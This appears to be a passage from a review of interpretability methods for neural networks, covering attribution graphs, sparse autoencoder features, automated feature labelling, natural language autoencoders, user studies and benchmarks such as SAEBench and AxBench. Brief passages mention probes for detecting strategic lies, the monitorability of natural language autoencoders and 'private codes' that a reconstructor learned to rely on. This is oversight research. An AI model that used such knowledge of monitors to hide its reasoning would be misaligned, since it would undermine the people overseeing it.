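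An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows. To score a feature's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every arrow and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the values along each path and add up the paths. Suppose that the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature P and 0.4 from feature Q, and that P gets half of its own input from Q and half from an error node. The influence of Q is

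0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7,

and the error node accounts for the remaining 0.3. Taking absolute sizes means that this score, like the Sobol index, doesn't distinguish support from opposition.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the method on an 18-layer model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They use two scores to measure how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score also gives partial credit for each step that features explain. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. For one garbled request to write malicious software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show why the model refused.

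Error nodes make the graph's output match the original model's exactly, but the graph may still describe a different mechanism. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched features off and compared the results with the graph. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between the influence score and the actual effect was 0.72. Influence also predicted effects on the output much better than activation strength or the direct arrows alone did.

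A broader test was less favourable. It changed activations in the original model and in its replacement, then compared the effects on later layers. After one layer, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew significantly over further layers. The size of the effects became especially inaccurate, and more so with larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also improved the reconstructions and made the features more interpretable, so this result doesn't show that they are worse overall. But a graph with smaller errors isn't necessarily a better guide to an intervention's effects.

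Fixing the attention patterns also removes a large part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came just after "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise omits how the model selected 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

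### Importance in very large dictionaries

The basic calculation, an amount multiplied by a gradient, carried over from image classifiers almost unchanged. The guarantee at the last layer did not carry over, so researchers rely on the correlations of 0.8 and 0.72 instead. These correlations justify using attribution to choose which features to test, but researchers still need an intervention to show that a particular feature matters.

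Feature splitting probably makes it harder to detect redundant concepts by removing them one at a time. If several of the eleven San Francisco features in Anthropic's largest dictionary are active and any one is enough to produce the model's answer, removing each one alone will make it look unimportant. Removing related features together would avoid this, but the researcher first has to decide which ones to group.

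Concepts can also matter by being absent. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features for being unable to answer, which the model suppresses when it recognises a name. Explaining why the model invents facts about someone requires knowing why these features are off. But ablation and gradient times input both give an inactive feature a score of zero, and the graphs omit it by default. A researcher with 25 concepts for a class can try adding each absent one in turn. Ameisen and colleagues had up to 30 million features, so they had to know roughly what to look for. They found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

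## Giving concepts names

An extraction method returns a vector, and running it over a dataset gives the inputs where the concept is strongest. Researchers then add a name, such as "California" or "capitals", which is a hypothesis because it predicts where the concept will be present in inputs that nobody has looked at. Fel and colleagues based the name "ski pants" on image crops, but a concept for "legs in deep snow" might produce much the same crops. Testing the concept on a photograph of ski pants on a shop hanger would help decide between the two names.

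### Names that people gave to image concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues first checked whether ACE's clusters looked like single concepts. They showed 30 people six images at a time and asked which one was conceptually different from the rest. Half the questions used ACE's concepts and half used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants picked the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones.

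Agreeing on a name was harder. In a second study, 30 participants saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class, picked the more meaningful group, and described it in one word. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, but on average only 56% of them used the most frequent word or a synonym. The two most frequent words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "person" or "human" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A reader would expect the concept in different images depending on the name, since a photograph of someone from behind shows a person but no face.

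Zhang and colleagues compared names across methods, with 157 participants from a crowdsourcing platform. Each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, picked the matching candidate, and named each candidate in one or two words. The researchers measured agreement by converting the names into word vectors and averaging the cosine similarity between participants.

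| Classifier and images | Measure | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Correct matches | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Similarity of names | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | Correct matches | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | Similarity of names | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50, birds | Correct matches | 81% | 79% | 57% |
| ResNet50, birds | Similarity of names | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

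Guessing would give 20% correct matches. NMF clearly beat PCA on matching in all three settings, but it beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3. For the names, the differences were significant only for the birds, where participants agreed less about PCA's concepts. Similarity between word vectors is also a rough measure, because words like "beak" and "wing" occur in similar texts and so have related vectors, although they name different things.

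The participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had understood a concept. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, those who saw PCA's concepts reported the same confidence as those who saw NMF's (78%) but made half as many correct matches.

### Handing the work to a language model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both naming neurons and checking the names. GPT-4 read passages that showed how strongly a neuron fired on each token, and wrote a short explanation. In a test called simulation, it then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a passage from that explanation alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

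They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 explanations (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether the neurons fired on all the texts their explanations covered and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named. Cammarata's later audit of the same model was much more favourable, so some of the low scores probably reflect poor labelling.

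Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, select 40 passages of 32 tokens where it fires, and mark the active tokens and their strength.
3. Have the language model Llama 3.1 70B write one short description.
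4. Have a language model use the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages, including some where it doesn't fire.

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, so they introduced tests that need less compute. They also had people rate how well 81 of the descriptions fitted particular passages, and correlated these ratings with each score.

| Score | What it tests | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
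|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly does the feature fire on each token? | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Does the feature fire anywhere in the passage? | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens the ones where it fires? | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | How similar are the description and the passage? | About $50 | 0.32 |

The scoring costs are for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model for every method except embedding. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the descriptions costs $200 per million features. At the token prices implied by their scoring costs, processing the example passages alone would cost about $400 per million features, but either amount is tiny compared with the cost of paying people.

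In a typical setup, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 and the median detection score was 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. A description can score well on one test and poorly on the other. One description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It covered the right kind of token but was too vague about the passages in which the feature fires.

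### Precision against recall

A label's precision is the share of the passages it picks out that activate the feature, and its recall is the share of the activating passages that it picks out. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' study fires on "buffer" and related words, but also on "buff" and on the television series *Buffy*. When the language model saw only the examples that activated the feature most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, and this description had a detection accuracy of 0.74. A description based on examples of all strengths included "buff" and "Buffy" and had an accuracy of 0.93.

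Paulo and colleagues give only the accuracy for these labels, but the following invented counts would produce the same figures:

| Label | Picked out of 100 activating passages | Picked out of 100 other passages | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers only | 52 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Buffers, "buff" and "Buffy" | 92 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With these counts, the passages the narrow label picks out nearly always activate the feature, but the label misses almost half of the activating passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar imbalance, with an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64. It attributes the lower recall to labels that reflect the strongest examples and miss the weaker ones.

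Showing the labeller weaker examples helps on average, but it can hide the pattern. For a feature that fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers, the strongest examples led to a label with an accuracy of 0.89. A wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which did little better than guessing.

A balanced test also makes precision look much better than it would be in ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. Suppose the buffer feature fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages. Among 100,000 passages, the narrow label would correctly match 52 of the 100 activating ones and, at the same error rate of 4%, wrongly match about 4,000 others. Its precision would be about 1%.

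### Labels that pass the test and still mislead

Testing a label on randomly chosen passages can fail to show that it is too broad. If a feature fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word bank" could still score well, because hardly any random passage will contain "bank" in the financial sense. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test that includes passages where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar concept vector does. Its labelling procedure also draws examples from all levels of activation, and two language models test each other's descriptions.

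Random passages also rarely reveal when a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such failures without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 1 million features, they examined 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

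People judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so the generated text was not the main problem. The sample excluded 79% of the features, mostly because they were too rare or needed a longer context, so the proportion in the full dictionary could differ. Absorption is one possible cause of the gaps.

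A good label score doesn't show that the model uses the feature, since autoencoders trained on random networks can get similar scores. Researchers also don't always need a label to test whether a feature is coherent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applies an intruder test like ACE's to sparse autoencoders, so that a feature's quality can be measured separately from that of its description.

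### Naming a feature by its effects

A description of what activates a feature can leave out what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. The label of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron also left out what the neuron does.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to label a feature by its effects. VocabProj multiplies the concept vector by the table the model uses at its last step to turn an activation into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

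One feature fires on text about business and financial competition and promotes words about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest its likely role, which is to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

One test of the descriptions used three sets of text, one generated while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying other features. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the description. Labels based on outputs usually did better on this test, while labels based on activating texts did better at predicting what activates the feature. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. It therefore makes sense to check a feature's effects before relying on a label drawn from its inputs for steering.

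Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, so keeping only features with high detection scores could discard it, even though its effect is easy to describe.

### Automatic names for visual concepts

The images that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading too. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to name sparse autoencoder features from synthetic faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images. One feature stood for unusually pale staining in tissue, but its strongest activations could be on empty slides. Empty slides do have little stain, but the labeller can't learn anything about tissue from them.

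To test each name, GPT-4.1 used it to predict which new images activated the feature. With the most extreme images as examples, the F1 score was 64% for tissue images and 65% for satellite images. Drawing examples at random from a wider range of activations raised the scores to about 70% and 71%.

Another approach was to generate pairs of images that differed only in the concept. This helped slightly with faces, where it is easy to imagine the same person with and without glasses, but it did worse than random negative examples on the other two collections. Removing "open water" from a satellite image may mean replacing most of the picture, and it isn't clear what should take its place.

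### Describing an activation without a dictionary

So far, each name has belonged to a concept vector and applied wherever that vector was active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that doesn't use a dictionary of concept vectors. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and outputs an estimate of the original activation. The description serves the same role as the code in a sparse autoencoder.

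The measure of success is the variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²),

where a is the activation, â its reconstruction and ā the average activation. Training starts with summaries of ordinary text that another model wrote, which gets the variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The final values were between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in the reconstruction error requires readable text, so the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting too far keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

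In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model then tended to end the poem with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time. This is causal evidence that the description captured something about the planned rhyme.

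The same descriptions contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the prompt. Another description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often right than claims about details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

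### Why a good reconstruction allows false details

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly. A description that mentions Korean dynastic records narrows the possibilities greatly, even if it names the wrong book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear classifiers did better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

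*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in descriptions from a public natural language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to contain. Still, the score evidently depends much more on the general subject than on the details. Dingeto's other tests suggest that the activations contained little of this detail.

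In small artificial experiments, Dingeto also found private codes, false wordings that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of such codes in Anthropic's models. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, which would be unlikely if the information depended on exact wording. But a paraphrase can preserve a false claim, so this test doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

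Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims in the descriptions. After ordinary training on Qwen3-8B, they added 50 rounds in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This substantially improved accuracy, but applying the same rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge can check only claims about the text, not those about the model's internal processing, which are of most interest.

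They also found that as training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a maths problem. A description can receive a higher reward for repeating parts of the text than for including useful information like this.

Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of compute. A feature needs only one label, which everyone can reuse, but a natural language autoencoder writes a new description for every activation. If each description were 500 tokens long, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require about 5 million tokens of description. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This worked well for information spread across a passage, but it diluted signals that appeared at only one token.

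### Cheaper names and the limits of their accuracy

Naming concepts at scale no longer takes much human labour. A language model can now write a million names for a few hundred dollars, and checking them by detection costs about $5,900. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person got similar scores, so a more skilled labeller may not improve the names much.

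The accuracy of the names depends partly on the features themselves. Meissen and colleagues also named vectors trained on known facial attributes. The automatic names had an F1 score of 85%, close to the 88% for the true names. On the same collection of faces, names for sparse autoencoder features reached only 67%. Known attributes are probably easier to name, but the gap suggests that many features don't closely match any short description.

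Paulo and colleagues found that features from larger dictionaries had higher label scores, but Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity in all seven designs they compared. A feature called "harmful requests" could therefore have a better label score in a larger dictionary and still miss more harmful requests.

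## Do extracted concepts help people or tasks

A concept can have an accurate name and still be of little use. Knowing that a classifier has a concept for snow may not help someone predict how it will label the next photograph, and a language model's feature for flattery may be a poor tool for making the model flatter less. Researchers tested the usefulness of the older methods partly on people, but have tested sparse autoencoders mostly on benchmark tasks.

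### Predicting a classifier's decisions

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how well explanations help people predict a model. Participants study some images together with the classifier's decisions and, depending on their group, an explanation of each decision. They then look at new images and say what the classifier will decide. Nobody gets explanations at this stage, because an explanation can give the decision away. Participants never see the correct labels either, since they have to predict the classifier's answers, including its mistakes. The score is

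utility = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them),

where accuracy is the average over three sessions. A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference, and a lower value means that people did better without them.

Colin and colleagues tested heat maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision, on 1,150 online participants. Each group had different members, so nobody could do better just from having seen the images before. A control group got heat maps that showed only which parts of an image catch the eye, to check whether people improve simply because they have something extra to look at. The test has three scenarios:

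- A classifier tells huskies from wolves by looking at the background, such as snow or grass, and participants have to discover this.
- A classifier sorts leaves that people without training in botany can't tell apart, so participants have to work out what it looks for.
- A classifier tells red foxes from kit foxes, and participants see images of which it got half wrong.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues put ACE and CRAFT through the same test.

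| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control heat map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best real heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts without their locations | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With CRAFT, people predicted the husky-or-wolf classifier correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% without explanations. This is a utility of 1.53, close to the maximum of 1.62 for perfect predictions. On the leaf task, accuracy rose from 75% to 86%, but the best heat map reached 85%. On the fox task, people were right only 52% of the time with CRAFT's concepts, compared with 60% without explanations, and no method beat that 60%.

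The husky-or-wolf classifier is probably especially well suited to concept-based explanations, because a few crops of snow and grass are enough to reveal its rule. The fox classifier's mistakes may not follow such a simple rule. Colin and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which concept-based explanations didn't help people find the known biases of a classifier for artificial images.

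They also found that standard faithfulness measures did not predict which heat maps would help people. A heat map's visual complexity better predicted when it would fail. These results matter for the faithfulness measures in earlier sections.

### Replacing the person with a language model

Testing one method in one scenario cost Colin and colleagues about $50. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human participants with the language model GPT-4o-mini and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. The language model receives a description of the task and the important concepts for each class, usually with some example texts and the classifier's decisions on them. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts, which come without explanations.

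They applied this to classifiers of film reviews, tweets and short biographies, and extracted concepts for all classes together. They ranked the methods by comparing them in pairs under identical conditions and counting how many others each one beat or equalled. NMF, the method behind ICE and CRAFT, came first, slightly ahead of sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which tied for second. The model's own neurons came fourth and giving no explanation came fifth, so PCA and a closely related method did worse than no explanation.

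The ranking is less certain than it might seem from the number of experiments. NMF could run only on classifiers modified to have no negative activations, and the neurons did better on one of the two modified classifiers. The sparse autoencoder was an older design, and nobody checked whether people would produce the same ranking. When the prompts used the real class names, the type of explanation made no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini classified the texts without using the concepts. The explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names like "surgeon" with labels like "Class_0".

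*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, casts doubt on both versions of the test. It largely reproduces the ranking and extends the test to newer language models and other kinds of explanation. With real class names, explanations usually helped, but only a little. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. A language model that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so it must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

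The quality of the concepts hardly affected these scores. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described "dentist" mainly by the absence of words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", while a sparse autoencoder used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

Hiding the class names creates a different problem. The researchers added a sham method whose concepts are just the class names, so that its explanation for Class_0 is "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but the sham method scored higher than every real method because its concepts revealed to the language model what the hidden labels stood for. Real methods may also have benefited from this, since a method will score well if a concept's most typical words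 reveal the class, whether or not the concept explains the decision.

### People and sparse autoencoder features

Few studies look at people using sparse autoencoder features, and most are small. None seems to have repeated Colin and colleagues' test by measuring whether the features help people predict a model's decisions.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that helps users find the features connected with a particular mistake, such as those active on science articles that the classifier mistook for business news. Five PhD students spent 30 minutes using it to explore a news classifier with 6,144 features. They found the tool's feature rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the features, partly because the features didn't always behave as expected on test sentences. The study collected the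 students' opinions but did not test whether they could predict the classifier's output afterwards.

Other studies evaluate the tool or the features instead of the model. *ConceptViz* (2025) had 12 computer science students evaluate a program for exploring features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people judged whether features were interpretable, and in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 16 people named two features each. *SAEExplainer* (2026) asked three people to read a feature's description and pick which of two texts activated it. With the best descriptions, they chose correctly for about 44 of 50 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. This shows that people can use a description to predict which text activates a feature, but not that knowing the feature helps them predict what the model will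 do.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight automatic tests of sparse autoencoders. Five of them measure things discussed in earlier sections: the loss from using reconstructions, the accuracy of automatic labels, the detection of a concept by a single feature, absorption, and the editing of one fact without changing others. The remaining three ask whether removing a few features has the intended effect:

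- In the unlearning test, the researchers find features that are much more active on specialised biology texts than on ordinary ones, and force them to negative values whenever they fire. The model should then fail questions on that area of biology but still answer questions on other subjects.
- Another test starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers set a small number of gender features, usually 20, to zero and measure how much better the classifier becomes at recognising professions.
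- The last test removes the features most relevant to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each. Good reconstruction did not reliably predict the other results. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs, but did best on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity.

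Larger dictionaries improved the reconstructions and label scores for every design, but absorption got worse, and most designs became less able to remove the influence of gender. This decline remained when the researchers varied how many features they removed, so it wasn't just because they had removed a smaller share of the larger dictionaries' features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that concepts had split into too many pieces, which would make them harder to isolate in a few features.

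SAEBench compares autoencoders mainly with one another, so a high score doesn't mean an autoencoder is the best method for a task. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods do better on several of the tasks.

### Steering and detection against simple methods

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that a feature can steer a model, but a user can also just ask the model to talk about the bridge. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting for 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from Gemma Scope feature labels. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half containing the concept, for less than one cent.

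The detection test measures how well a method can tell texts with the concept from texts without it. Some texts without the concept are deliberately made difficult by using a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model responds to an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model grades the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets 0 on any criterion gets 0 overall. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths and used the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

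| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
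| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Taking the concepts from the autoencoder's own labels can put it at a disadvantage. If a label is wrong, the test evaluates the feature on a concept it doesn't represent, while the rival methods learn directly from examples of that concept. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to pick the best feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the deficit in detection came from the labels, not the concept vectors. Even so, the best feature detected concepts only about as well as counting words did.

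Choosing features this way didn't help with steering. Similarly, the linear classifier had one of the best detection scores but one of the worst steering scores. A vector that separates two groups of texts well may not change the model's output in the intended way.

Prompting did so well partly because developers train these models to follow instructions, and every concept in the test could be written as an instruction. The difference between average activations is a closer comparison to the autoencoder because it also steers with a single vector. It scored higher than the autoencoder at all four layers, though both scores were low. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found a similar advantage for such vectors in tests of controlling answer format.

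### Probing and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder codes than on the activations. According to *Position*, they assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy, and used the activation of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. They also tried training sets that were small, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. The probe on the codes did not do better than the one on the activations in any of these settings.

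*Position* explains this by noting that a code can't contain more information about the text than the activation from which the encoder computed it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a representation with less information can still make learning easier, especially from a few examples, if the relevant concept has its own feature. A probe on the code could then use a single number, while a probe on the activation has to learn weights for thousands of neurons. This advantage could have appeared with the small and mislabelled training sets, but it did not.

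Comparisons between sparse autoencoder features and a model's original activations have had mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) tested classifiers on predicting how a language model with 9 billion parameters would respond to questions, with or without misleading context. Classifiers using sparse autoencoder features often did as well as those using the original activations, and sometimes better.

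Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority (Smith and colleagues). In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls this the turning point in opinion and says that the team moved to probes, which work very well for tasks such as detecting strategic lies. Although sparse autoencoders didn't help in their own research, agarriga argues that the backlash has gone too far. Google DeepMind continued some work on sparse autoencoders, releasing *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025.

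### Choosing better features

Later work suggests that AxBench underestimated what autoencoders can do. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the tokens that the feature's concept vector most directly promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is amplified. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Researchers who choose features by labels based on their inputs will therefore often choose ones that steer poorly.

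In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label features, and came close to the LoRA score on AxBench. This is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in Wu and colleagues' results. Using labelled data also gives up part of the autoencoder's main advantage, that nobody has to collect examples of a concept beforehand.

Choosing an autoencoder for its readable features may not help either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared several autoencoder designs on language models of different sizes and reported a clear gap between how interpretable the autoencoders are and how well they steer the models.

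### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In all these tests, someone names a concept in advance. *Position* argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to questions whose answer is an unknown concept. A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was relevant, even if it is a familiar concept such as surprise.

The main example is HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) for finding out what distinguishes texts with different outcomes, such as headlines that attract more or fewer readers. It has three steps:

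1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model name each feature, and treat the name as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement".

Movva and colleagues compared their method with asking a language model directly for hypotheses, with older statistical methods for finding topics and phrases, and with using the embeddings without the autoencoder. Their method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

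Imperfect features do less harm in generating hypotheses than in detection or steering. A feature that misses a fifth of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis. A researcher can then label whether each headline is about protests and test the hypothesis without the feature.

The same approach can reveal what a language model may be learning from its training data. Developers often train models on human judgments of which of two answers is better. A second study by Movva and colleagues, which *Position* also describes, looked for features that predict these judgments. In some of the data, people tended to prefer toxic answers and reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability. A developer who didn't know this could train a model towards aims nobody intended. Other researchers have used features to find differences between two versions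 of a model. In one case, the larger version was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts.

Features can also reveal unexpected steps in a model's computation. When Anthropic's researchers studied how a model adds 36 and 59, they found one feature for adding numbers near 40 and 50 and another for sums ending in 5. Together, these features lead the model to 95.

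### Does the distinction explain the results

The split between known and unknown concepts fits the largest comparisons. AxBench and the 113 probing tasks both start with a given concept, and autoencoders did poorly on both. CRAFT's success with huskies and wolves also fits, because participants didn't know in advance that the background mattered, although CRAFT uses NMF rather than an autoencoder.

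Some results don't fit this split between known and unknown concepts. Participants in the fox scenario didn't know the classifier's rule either, but CRAFT's concepts made their predictions worse. Wu and colleagues mention an experiment with a concept known from the start, in which autoencoders gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions (a notation for searching text) in its code. *Position* accepts that autoencoders may become competitive on known concepts and cites several encouraging results.

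The pattern may also have more to do with the strength of the baselines than with the autoencoders. When a researcher knows the concept, examples are easy to generate, and a method that learns from them is hard to outperform. Such methods aren't available when the concept is unknown, so an autoencoder is compared with weaker alternatives. Its advantage could therefore shrink as language models get better at reading large collections of text and proposing hypotheses themselves. *Position* also doesn't list k-means or NMF among its baselines for hypothesis generation, so the result doesn't show that the task needs a sparse autoencoder. ACE had already found unexpected concepts with k-means.

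The evidence is also uneven. The negative results cover hundreds of concepts and tasks, while many of the positive ones consist of a few successful discoveries. Movva, who led the work on hypothesis generation, is also one of the two lead authors of *Position*. Independent tests with a known answer would make the positive case much stronger. For example, researchers could hide a bias in a dataset and compare how often different methods find it.

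Researchers can combine the two kinds of method. They can search an autoencoder's dictionary for a concept they hadn't considered, generate labelled examples of it for less than a cent, and train a simpler probe to detect it.

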